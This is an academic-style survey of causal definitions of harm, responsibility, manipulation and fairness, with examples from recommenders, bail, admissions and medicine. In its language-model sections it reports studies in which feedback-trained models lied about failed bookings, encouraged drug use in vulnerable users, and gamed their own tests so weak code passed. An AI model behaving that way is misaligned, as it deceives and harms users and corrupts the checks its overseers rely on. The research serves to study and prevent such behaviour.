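A default utility can also hide harm. If Alice steals money from Bob and a colleague replaces it, Bob ends up at his default utility, so H1 fails and the definition counts the theft as harmless.

Richens and colleagues also object to comparing each action with the best alternative for each patient. Doctors normally measure a drug's harm against a placebo, and would call treatment 1 less effective for the 16 patients rather than harmful. Nobody could have known in advance which patients those were.

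*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) offers a way to avoid this. It defines A as a cause of B if, given some true fact C, B would not have happened but for A. Whether A counts as a cause therefore depends on which facts are allowed as C. Suppose Bob runs from a bomb that he could have defused by entering a 100-digit code. Under the earlier definition, running away caused the explosion, because one of the codes would have worked. If C may contain only simple facts joined by "and", the answer depends on which code Bob would have entered had he stayed, so running away was not a cause if he did not know the right one.

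This version compares treatment 1 with what the doctor would otherwise have done. Treatment 1 still harms 16 patients in 100 if the doctor would have given treatment 2, but harms none if the doctor would have done nothing. The change brings the theory closer to one that uses a default action, except that the default is what the agent would have done rather than an action a designer selects. This version works less well when the code has only one digit, because Bob could easily have tried every digit.

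The last objection is that checking for harm can take too much computation. It can require trying every set of variables to hold fixed, and 20 variables have about a million sets. Beckers and colleagues prove that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. They reply that most models will be small, that the plain but-for test is much faster and often enough, and that large policy models contain symmetries. For example, if 100 platforms are interchangeable, only the number held fixed matters, which leaves 101 cases instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Symmetry helps less with real people, because they have different friends and read different things.

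### Sharing out responsibility

When three platforms together harm Dana, we still need a way to decide how much of the loss to attribute to each. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern) defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

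Each platform's degree is 1/3 if any one of them could have started the run, 1/2 if it took two, and 1 if it took all three. These degrees add up to 1, 1.5 and 3 respectively, so a court could not use them directly to divide the damages. The degrees can also be equal when the platforms' roles differ. Suppose platform C could have started the run alone, while A and B could have done so only together. All three then have a degree of 1/2, although preventing the run would have required C, but only one of A and B, to withhold the rumour.

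*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the measure for this and proposes the Shapley value, which averages a participant's contribution over every order in which the group could form. Here it gives C a share of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. The shares add up to 1, so they are better suited to dividing damages.

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that an agent should expect, given its beliefs before acting. If one of ten marksmen has a live bullet and none of them knows who, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, although only one caused the death. Suppose one platform could start the run alone and thinks that each of the other two has an independent 50% chance of showing the rumour. Its degree of blame for joining in is

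¼ × 1 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ⅓ = 7/12.

By comparison, its decision has only a 1/4 chance of making the difference. The measure leaves out intentions, and Chockler and Halpern do not offer it as a complete account of moral blame. A court could also use the beliefs the platform should have had.

### Several AI systems at once

The choice of definition matters in practice when many AI systems affect the same people. Suppose each platform's ranking system gains a little from showing the rumour and receives a large penalty for any harm, measured by comparison with what would have happened had it not shown the rumour. If the other two platforms show it, the third's decision makes no difference to the harm, so it shows the rumour too. This is true of each platform, however large the penalty. If none of them shows it, any platform that started would cause the whole loss, so none starts. The penalty therefore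 deters the platforms from starting to show the rumour but does not make them stop once all three are showing it.

A penalty for being part of a cause would solve this, because each system could avoid it by withholding the rumour, whatever the others did. But penalising every participant for the full loss would be excessive in other settings. For example, a navigation app could hardly send a car through a town where the traffic as a whole was making someone ill. Multiplying each system's penalty by its degree of responsibility would avoid this, but the deterrent would weaken as systems were added. If any of 100 platforms could start the run, each would be penalised for only a hundredth of the loss.

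If only the platform that starts the run pays, the others have an incentive to wait for someone else to start it and then join in.

The systems may also be copies of one another. If all three platforms license the same ranking model, one of them would most naturally have withheld the rumour because the model rated it as false, and then none of them would have shown it. Halpern and Pass's definition allows this reasoning back to earlier causes, so each platform's decision passes the but-for test. The same reasoning can make Billy a cause of the broken bottle, if the most similar situation in which he doesn't throw is one where Suzy doesn't either. It seems better to give the supplier's choice of model its own variable. With a different choice there would have been no run, so the supplier harmed Dana on both accounts.

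## Counting some causal routes and not others: manipulation and discrimination

Richens and colleagues counted Alice's theft from Bob as a harm by leaving out the part of its effect that ran through Eve. Designers have other reasons to leave out part of an AI system's effect on people. A recommender system, which chooses the posts a social media platform shows each user, can get more clicks by finding posts that users already like or by changing what they like. A college may accept that an applicant's race affects an admissions decision by one route but object to another. Designers can state both concerns exactly using path-specific effects, which are the parts of a cause's effect that travel along chosen routes in the causal graph.

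### Two routes from a feed to a click

Suppose a platform can show a user either a balanced feed or an outrage feed. The choice affects clicks both directly and through the user's taste for outrage, which settles at 2 on a ten-point scale under the balanced feed and at 6 under the outrage feed. In the balanced feed, the user clicks on 10 posts a day whatever their taste, while in the outrage feed the number of daily clicks is 4 plus twice their taste score.

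| Feed | Clicks with a taste of 2 | Clicks with a taste of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 | 10 |
| Outrage | 8 | 16 |

If the platform switches from balanced to outrage, the taste changes too, and clicks rise from 10 to 16. The total effect is 6. To isolate the direct route, we change the feed but keep the taste at the value it would have had under the default action, here the balanced feed:

Clicks(outrage, Taste(balanced)) − Clicks(balanced, Taste(balanced)) = 8 − 10 = −2.

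A system that maximises total clicks chooses the outrage feed, and one that counts only the direct route keeps the balanced feed.

Pearl's general definition works the same way in larger graphs. The analyst chooses some of the arrows and computes each variable in turn, passing new values along the chosen arrows and default values along the others. In the example, the effect along the route through taste alone is 0, because a user with a taste of 6 still clicks on 10 posts in the balanced feed. The two path-specific effects therefore add up to −2, although the total effect is 6. The stronger taste adds clicks only when the user sees the outrage feed, so there is no single answer to how many of the extra clicks came from changing the user.

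### Training a recommender to ignore changed preferences

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned this calculation into a training objective. They call part of an AI system's surroundings "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage things by deliberately influencing. Examples are political beliefs, which it may be unethical for a designer to rank, and the market price of an asset, which the law may forbid a trader to manipulate.

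Let Z be the delicate state, ā the default action and π the policy the agent will follow later. The agent scores an action a by

U(π, a, Z(ā)),

which is the total reward when everything else responds to a but Z takes the values it would have had under ā. In this calculation the action cannot alter Z, so the agent gains nothing by trying. Farquhar and colleagues prove this with a graphical test. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if the graph contains a path from the action through that variable to the reward, and the objective cuts every path from the action to Z.

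The first test is a small game in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific agent computes its score as if the person stayed put, so the short path is worth nothing and the agent takes the long one.

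In another version, the agent acted at random one time in ten, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. It then took the short path, because the person was already there. Farquhar and colleagues consider this sensible flexibility, and often it is. But it has the same weakness as measuring harm against what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. A recommender that had accidentally made a user's tastes more extreme would treat the new tastes as its starting point and cater to them.

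The second test used a simulated platform with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and those who received good recommendations visited more often. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful. This favoured recommenders that made their users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues replaced users' actual preferences in the selection score with an estimate of what those preferences would otherwise have been. They tried three estimates: the preferences users started with, preferences assumed to drift slowly, and the preferences users would have had with a random recommender.

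All three slowed the change in preferences over 100 runs, with about the same accuracy as ordinary training. The estimate based on a random recommender did slightly better than the others. Users' loyalty to the platform grew as before. The designers intended this because they had not classed loyalty as delicate.

None of the three stopped users' preferences from drifting. Even a recommender that chose topics at random changed preferences somewhat, and accurate recommenders changed them faster because they showed the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that unintended side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people face influences from many directions. That seems optimistic about the users a platform has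 most reason to worry about. As the paper notes, the content someone finds most interesting today may also be what would radicalise them, and a system with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still recommend it.

The objective is also hard to estimate. Suppose that good recommendations make people visit more often, and that visits both produce clicks and change tastes. The objective includes the effect of visits on clicks but leaves out their effect on tastes. The calculation therefore needs the same person's clicks to respond as if they visited more often, and their tastes as if they did not, which no experiment can arrange. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can identify such effects only one step ahead. Designers can compute effects over more steps in a simulator, but the result then depends on how the simulator models changes in people.

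### Penalising departures from natural preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, keep the route through preferences in the objective and add two terms to counteract it. Their recommender maximises the sum of three engagement scores for the items it leads a user to choose. The first score uses the user's preferences when choosing, the second uses the user's initial preferences, and the third uses the "natural" preferences the user would have developed without the system's influence. Ideally, natural preferences would be those of someone who could see and digest all the available content. Since nobody can, Carroll and colleagues use a random recommender as a substitute.

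In the feed example, suppose the user's initial and natural tastes are both 2. The outrage feed scores 16 + 8 + 8 = 32 and the balanced feed scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, so the recommender still chooses the outrage feed. If the designers double the weight on the last two scores, the totals become 48 and 50, and the recommender chooses the balanced feed. A penalty of this kind has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from changing people, whereas the path-specific objective removes that gain.

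Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. They built the simulation so that users in certain regions made more predictable choices, which gave a far-sighted recommender an incentive to shift users' preferences toward those regions.

| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
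| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system without a penalty got the most engagement by leading people to items that they would not originally have valued at all. The penalised system did much better on the last two measures, which is unsurprising because it was trained on them. The drop of about 30% in current engagement is more informative. The paper calls this drop slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably consider it significant.

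A real platform cannot observe preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from users' past clicks and predict how a new recommender would change them. When tested on the simulated users, a penalised system trained entirely on these predictions scored 15.5 in total, while an unpenalised one scored 3.4. The model ranked the two correctly but predicted a score of 7.2 for the unpenalised system, more than twice its true score. The method also must assume how people choose between items given their preferences, and real preferences probably depend on far more than the mix of content people expect to see.

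### Which preferences should count

Comparing against natural preferences assumes that those preferences are the right ones to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines that assumption by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to the AI system. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He objects at first, so the initial exposure scores −100. Once he believes the theories, he wants more of them, and each further exposure scores +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

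They compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him here, but if he already believed the theories, the system would keep him believing them. Scoring by his final preferences permits any influence he ends up approving of. Planning only one step ahead removes some incentives to influence people and creates others. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately but loses people's trust later.

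Carroll and colleagues group the path-specific recommender with objectives that use natural preferences, and show how these can fail too. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would not pursue it without encouragement and would hate being one. Without the system's influence, he would keep the ambition. A system that scores his life by that preference will therefore push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step scores −10 by the preferences he has as a poet. The change in his preferences is a side effect of giving him the life he wanted beforehand, and the system is not rewarded for it.

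Their most cautious proposal allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to inaction. For Bob, no policy passes this test, so the system can only do nothing. The rule could still permit useful influence in the easy cases, where all versions of a person agree.

The harder problem is that good and bad influence can have the same mathematical description. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that Bob dreads at first but later would not give up, every number can stay the same, yet many people would now want the system to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to determine the right objective from the formal structure.

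### Experiments with language models

Chatbots can influence the people who rate them in more ways than a feed can. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who would reward it for doing so. It learned to do this even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and still behaved properly with the rest.

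Adding safety training throughout did little to reduce the behaviour, although it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated and the model is old, so we can infer little from the experiment about how often this happens in products. But it does show that a manipulative route can remain after attempts to remove its visible results one at a time.

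Removing the route itself is an older idea. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, 2023) tried path-specific objectives against deception in two simple games. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tried a related method on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code scored partly by those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so almost any program could pass.

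The method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The score for the code therefore no longer affects how the model is trained to write the tests. The resulting model scored lower on the measured reward but did much better on high-quality tests it had not seen. A theorem about the causal graph explains why, by showing that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, so the method does not prevent flattery within a single reply. Removing the incentive also does not guarantee that the behaviour disappears, because a model may have learned it elsewhere.

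Flattery works because raters judge advice before they know how it will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge the advice. In simulations and an experiment with people, this made the advice more useful than standard feedback training did. The raters' beliefs still affect the reward, but advice that raises false hopes gets a lower reward once raters have seen the simulated outcome.

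These methods all deal with incentives, but *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) offers evidence that a chatbot can change people without an incentive to do so. Participants discussed dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to support participants' reasoning and no recommendation to promote. A comparison group read AI-written text but could not reply. Conversation temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. Cutting a causal route out of the objective would not prevent this kind of side effect, which may matter more than one person's change of mind if millions of conversations shift priorities in the same direction.

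Designers who want to leave changes of belief out of an objective would also have to predict them. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), four language models predicted how far people's beliefs would move in manipulative conversations, and their predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual shifts. Even the highest correlation corresponds to only about a fifth of the variation between people. Telling the models about each person's demographics and personality did not reliably improve the predictions.

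### Fairness as a limit on the effects of race

Anti-discrimination rules can also restrict causal routes, with a characteristic such as race or sex as the cause and a decision about the person as the effect. Kusner and colleagues proposed the best-known version, counterfactual fairness, in 2017. Let A be a person's group, X what the institution knows about them and D the decision. The rule is counterfactually fair if, for every other group a′,

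P(D(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(D = 1 | X = x, A = a).

The definition requires that people have the same chance of a favourable decision as they would have had if they had belonged to another group. Researchers dispute whether race can be a variable in a causal model, but we will assume for now that it can. Hiding race from the decision-maker is not enough to satisfy the definition, because race may have affected other things the decision-maker sees.

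*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with college admissions. In its graph, race affects educational opportunity, which affects both a student's preparation and test score. Preparation also affects the score. The college sees only race and the score.

In an invented example, opportunity affects a student's test score by two routes. Opportunity is 0 for a student from a disadvantaged group and 1 for the same student in the other group. Preparation is 60 + 10 × opportunity, and the test score is preparation + 5 × opportunity, where the last term represents the effect of things like paid coaching.

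| What changes | Preparation | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 |
| Race, by every route | 70 | 75 |
| Race, only by the route from opportunity straight to the score | 60 | 65 |

If the college admits students with 70 or more, it rejects this student but would have admitted the same student from the other group, which violates counterfactual fairness. Suppose the college regards preparation as a legitimate reason to prefer one student to another, and objects only to the advantage from coaching. Path-specific fairness then requires the decision to stay the same when race changes only along the coaching route. The score would be 65, so the student would still miss the cut-off and the college has met the requirement.

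Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, apply a similar idea to chatbots. They wrote about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference matters for a good answer. Where it didn't matter, they trained the model to give equally good answers to both prompts. Comparing the answers' scores directly is unreliable, because the reward model they used gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. They therefore rewrote the answers to one prompt to refer to the person in the other, and scored both sets under the same prompt. They report smaller differences between groups with no loss of overall quality, whereas standard reinforcement learning widened the differences.

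This requirement is narrower than the one Kusner and colleagues proposed. Changing "he" to "she" in a prompt keeps the rest of the person's story fixed, including a salary or medical history that might have been different if the person were a woman. It tests the direct route from information about the person's group to the model's answer. An engineer can run that test exactly, without working out how the person's life would have differed.

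In 2019, Kusner and colleagues moved from judging decisions to choosing interventions. In their example, some high schools in New York City offer no calculus, and a planner can fund classes at a limited number of schools. The planner wants to maximise the predicted number of students who take college entrance exams, while limiting how much any school's result may depend on its racial make-up. Suppose the model predicts that 70% of students at a mostly white school would take the exam if the school got a class, but only 55% if the same school, with the same class, were mostly Black. If the limit were 10 percentage points, this 15-point gap would exceed it, and the planner would have to fund a different set of schools.

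### Policies that everyone in a class would reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues studied what happens when a college treats these definitions as strict constraints. They also considered definitions that compare applicants by their potential outcomes. Counterfactual equalised odds, for instance, requires the college to admit the same proportion of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not.

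They prove that policies meeting most of these definitions are almost always "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that some other policy, offering no more places, is better according to every decision-maker in a certain class. In their example, the class contains everyone who values graduation and either values racial diversity or is indifferent to it. Such a person scores an applicant by the chance of graduating if admitted, plus a bonus λ ≥ 0 for members of an underrepresented group, where λ can differ from person to person.

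In the proof for equalised odds, any policy that is not dominated admits applicants whose value to the college exceeds a cut-off, which may differ between groups. With two groups, the number of places and the requirement that future graduates be admitted at equal rates across groups determine both cut-offs. Equalised odds also requires equal rates among applicants who would not graduate, and this then holds only by coincidence.

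Counterfactual fairness is more drastic in the admissions example, where it requires the college to admit everyone with the same probability. Suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 60% chance. If this person's race had been different, their test score could have been anything, so their chance in that case is an average over all applicants in the other group. Counterfactual fairness requires this average to be 60% too. Since nobody has a higher chance than 60%, everyone in the other group must have exactly 60%. By the same argument, so must everyone in the first group.

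To see the downside of this, suppose 200 people apply for 80 places. High scorers graduate 90% of the time and low scorers 30%. The majority group has 50 of each, and the underrepresented group has 30 high scorers and 70 low scorers. Instead of holding a lottery, the college could admit 39 high scorers from the majority group, plus all 30 high scorers and 11 low scorers from the underrepresented group.

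| | Lottery | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted from the underrepresented group | 40 | 41 |
| Expected graduates among those admitted | 43 | 65 |
| Low scorers admitted | 48 | 11 |

The alternative produces more graduates and slightly more diversity, so everyone who chooses a policy by these two goals prefers it. But the decision also affects the applicants. Low scorers lose most of their places, including 17 that would have gone to the underrepresented group, and some of these applicants would have graduated. "Worse for everyone" is therefore true only of the people choosing a policy by these goals.

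The theorems also assume that decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all. Applicants' values to the college must be spread smoothly, not bunched at a few levels as in the small example above. "Almost every" means that exceptions arise only from an exact coincidence in the data. The general result does not cover counterfactual predictive parity, which requires only that rejected applicants from each group would have graduated at the same rate. Nilforoshan and colleagues need further assumptions to show that it is dominated too.

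Defenders of causal fairness could answer in several ways. The lottery depends on race affecting each person's score unpredictably. If it lowered every disadvantaged student's score by the same 15 points, the college could lower that group's cut-off by 15 points and be counterfactually fair without a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues accept this exception but doubt that real effects are so uniform. A college could also collect information that race does not affect, though this may be hard to find. If age were the only such fact on file, the college could select by age and nothing else.

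Another answer is that few people want exact equality. A college that tolerated small differences might come close to the best achievable outcomes, and proving that a policy is dominated does not establish how much worse it is than the alternatives. The preferred alternatives also generally need a different cut-off for each race. US colleges may be unable to adopt them because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

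The most basic reply is that fairness may be worth having even when it produces fewer graduates and less diversity. A court does not convict the innocent to lower the crime rate, and an applicant may have a claim not to lose a place because of race, whatever the effect on graduation and diversity. This position is coherent, but in the admissions lottery it means giving up a lot of both. Nilforoshan and colleagues would put diversity and graduation directly into the objective and choose the policy with the best expected results. That still takes causal reasoning, because the college has to estimate who would graduate if admitted.

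### Choosing the routes

Computing a path-specific objective requires first deciding which routes count. The college that accepted preparation as a legitimate reason also accepted the effects of unequal schools, since those schools are why preparation differs. Another college could reasonably object to that route while keeping the same graph and numbers. Demir and colleagues had to make this kind of decision for every pair of prompts, using a policy they developed with domain experts. Experts can often say which medical questions depend on a patient's sex, but they have no similar authority over whether a college should compensate for bad schools.

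The recommender's solution would not work for an AI tutor. If designers treated a student's beliefs as delicate and removed every causal route through them from the objective, the tutor would have no incentive to teach. Designers want the tutor to change beliefs by explaining things, not by flattery or pressure, so they need separate variables for these two kinds of influence.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by whether the influence impairs a person's ability to reason, much as the European Union's AI Act does. Across nine studies, 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India either discussed a question with Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards that also favoured one side. The comparison therefore shows what the conversation added to one-sided information.

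Conversation changed both beliefs and behaviour, but this total effect includes the influence of good arguments as well as tricks. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues separately and found that their frequency did not consistently predict how far people were swayed. A designer therefore cannot assume that a model using fewer such cues has less manipulative influence. To measure that influence, researchers would need to vary the cues while keeping the arguments the same, and check whether people had understood the arguments.

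Consent also complicates the choice of which causal routes to count. Someone who asks an assistant for help to stop gambling wants it to change their preferences, and a system with no incentive to do so would serve them badly. The same person would object if a casino's app made them keener to gamble. Both systems act through the person's desire to gamble, so the graph could represent the difference only if it included a variable for what the person had asked for.

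## Whether preferences about what would have happened are coherent

A harm penalty scores an action partly by an outcome that never occurred. A recommender's objective does the same if it uses the tastes a user would have had under another feed. Since 2023, several statisticians have argued that choosing by such scores leads to absurd or inconsistent choices, and others have answered with a proof that the scores are consistent. Most of their examples are medical, but the arguments apply to counterfactual objectives in general.

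### Choosing the worse gun

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) imagine a player who must fire one of two guns. The current gun kills with probability 1/6 and the alternative with probability 1/7. The player follows a version of "first, do no harm" in which killing counts twice as much as saving. Switching guns scores +0.5 if it saves the player's life, −1 if it kills the player and 0 if it makes no difference.

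If the two guns are independent, there is a 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 chance that switching saves the player and a 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 chance that it kills. The expected score of switching is therefore

0.5 × 6/42 − 1 × 5/42 = −1/21.

The negative score implies that the player should keep the gun that is more likely to kill. Gelman and Mikhaeil say this makes no sense, and they seem to be right.

The same numbers apply to the 42 arrestees, with release in place of the first gun and bail in place of the second. Bail prevents six rearrests and causes five, so a judge with this scoring rule releases everyone and accepts one extra rearrest. Koch and colleagues find that choice reasonable, because a judge may think it worse for the state to cause a rearrest than to fail to prevent one. They add that ordinary utilities also give silly results in the wrong setting. A judge who subtracts a penalty for each use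 of bail will prefer release once the penalty exceeds 1/42 of the value of avoiding a rearrest, but nobody would attach such a penalty to using the safer gun.

The bail example is not a clean test, though. Detention is bad for people whether or not it leads to rearrest, and a factual objective could include that harm without comparing potential outcomes. Some of the appeal of releasing everyone probably comes from avoiding that harm.

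### Fixed facts and chance

Gelman and Mikhaeil give a cleaner comparison. Suppose the current antidote for a deadly snakebite fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails in the 1/7 who have a different, unrelated condition. The score for switching is again −1/21, but here it is easier to defend, because five people in 42 have a genetic make-up that means the switch will kill them. In the roulette case, the spin of the cylinder settles the outcome, so there is no particular person whom the safer gun would kill.

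They therefore propose averaging over this kind of chance before applying the harm penalty. Switching guns raises the player's chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7, which is a gain, so the score is 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84 and the player switches. For the snakebite, the penalty still applies person by person.

Whether an outcome is physically random does not always determine whether to treat it as chance. In another example from Gelman and Mikhaeil, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could arrange to lose those whose number is divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's outcome is fixed in advance, but by a number unrelated to anything relevant about the customer. They think it could make sense to treat this as chance too, depending on why one wanted the penalty.

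For the court, this decision changes both whether bail harms anyone and how it scores, even though the success rates are the same either way. In the invented division by age, 9 of the 14 younger arrestees avoid rearrest under either policy, while bail raises the number among the 28 older ones from 26 to 27. If each person's response to bail is a settled fact, bail harms five of the younger arrestees and scores −1/21. If age is the only relevant fact and the rest is chance, bail leaves every younger person's prospects unchanged and slightly improves the older ones', so it harms nobody and scores 1/84.

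Koch and colleagues object that "average first" does not define a single rule, because many formulas reproduce the original scores, which cover only survival and death. Given probabilities, some of these formulas favour the safer gun and others give −1/21 again. They also prove that, under mild conditions and with two options, a rule of this kind makes the same choices as some ordinary utility function, so the harm penalty has no effect on the decision. That is the desired result in the roulette case, but Gelman and Mikhaeil intend the penalty to matter where patients differ, as with a new headache drug that helps some people with migraine but works less well for everyone else.

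A more radical view is that there are no facts for the penalty to refer to. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue that individual potential outcomes make sense only if the universe is deterministic. Even then, they argue, a doctor could not act on information that nobody has, and should choose the treatment with the best chance of recovery for patients with the same known characteristics. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls Pearl's use of counterfactuals to choose treatments "utterly meaningless" and worries that counterfactual definitions of algorithmic fairness are another dangerous direction.

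Dawid and Senn also have an ethical objection, which they illustrate with an example from Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl. Among men with a certain disease, 49% recover with treatment and 21% without it. By combining a trial with records of what patients chose, and making strong assumptions, one can infer that treatment benefits 49% of the men and harms 21%. A doctor who requires treatment to benefit at least three times as many men as it harms will treat none of them, and 21% will recover instead of 49%.

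The same assumptions imply that men who want the treatment never recover without it, and that men who do not want it never recover with it. A better policy is therefore to ask each patient and follow their preference, which would achieve a recovery rate of 70%. Knowing who is likely to be harmed is often more useful for treating people differently than for penalising a treatment given to everyone. But the ethical objection depends on the assumption that only the number of recoveries matters, which someone who wants a harm penalty denies.

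In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) looks for a compromise between Dawid and Pearl. He agrees with Dawid that we should not assume determinism. Even if the world is deterministic in microscopic detail, a coarser description of it may not be, and there may be no realistic variable we could add to make it deterministic. This matters for social systems because concepts such as inflation and civil war can be causes, but nobody has decided how they correspond to microscopic facts.

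Beckers disagrees with Dawid and thinks that counterfactual probabilities still make sense if a model includes every relevant cause. Any remaining variation is then pure chance, and he treats a person's potential outcomes as independent of each other given those causes, as Dawid himself suggested in 2000. Independence gives a single probability where Pearl's approach often gives a range. For the man who was rearrested after release, the two success rates alone are consistent with any probability from 1/7 to 1 that bail would have prevented the rearrest. Beckers's method gives 6/7 if nothing about the man affects the outcome. If age is the only relevant cause, it gives 9/14 for a younger man and 27/28 for an older one.

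This answers the complaint that counterfactuals require determinism, but it doesn't solve the roulette problem, because Gelman and Mikhaeil got −1/21 by assuming independence. The requirement to include every cause is also hard to meet. A court's file on an arrestee, for example, is far from complete. Beckers thinks people can most plausibly meet the requirement for systems they have built themselves, such as computer programs.

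### Harm in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud raise a different problem, which would exist even if everyone agreed on the facts. Their hypothetical example has three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. The table shows the results for 36 patients under each option.

| Outcome, from worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
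|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 3. Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Cured, with side effects | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 6. Cured, without side effects | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If the utility of each outcome is its number in the list, the expected utility of every option is 3.5. Suppose a doctor adopts a new treatment whenever it leaves at least as many patients better off as worse off. If a patient's outcomes under the three options are independent, the comparisons are:

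- Strong antibiotics instead of no treatment: 21 better off, 15 worse off.
- Weak antibiotics instead of strong ones: 21 better off, 15 worse off.
- Weak antibiotics instead of no treatment: 11 better off, 25 worse off.

The doctor makes the first two changes and ends up with a treatment that leaves 25 of 36 patients worse off than no treatment would. Sawant and Stensrud show that, whether or not the outcomes are independent, each of the first two changes benefits at least half of the patients, while weak antibiotics leave at least 24 of the 36 worse off than no treatment would.

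By the same rule, the doctor should now go back to no treatment and start again. If every change cost a small fee, the doctor could go on paying forever. Decision theorists call this a money pump and regard it as a sign that something is wrong with the preferences.

The cycle arises because the rule counts people without measuring how much better or worse off they are. It gives surviving with a resistant infection instead of dying the same weight as being cured without nausea instead of with it. The penalty that Richens and colleagues proposed measures the size of each loss, and it cannot produce this cycle if the default is always the current treatment. A change then has to raise expected utility by more than λ times the harm it does. Every change therefore raises expected utility, so no series of changes can lead back to the start. In the tuberculosis example, where all three expected utilities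 are equal, an agent with this penalty would keep whichever treatment it began with, which is consistent but hard to justify to a patient.

### Harm as a worse prospect

Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition that avoids comparing two outcomes for the same person. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, call it interventionist harm. A treatment harms a patient with known relevant features l if

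E[U | do(treatment), L = l] < E[U | do(no treatment), L = l],

where U is utility and L stands for the features that the doctor can use to predict which option is better. They argue that this is closer to medical ethics, which judges a doctor by whether the treatment met a standard of due care when the doctor chose it. A trial can measure both sides of the inequality. Each option also has only one expected utility for a given patient, so the comparisons can never form a cycle.

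For the tuberculosis patients, no option is harmful compared with another, since all the expected utilities are 3.5. But this depends on the values assigned to the six outcomes. If they are 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. If they are 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that, for any order of the options, some set of values will produce it while still ranking death as worst and a clean cure as best.

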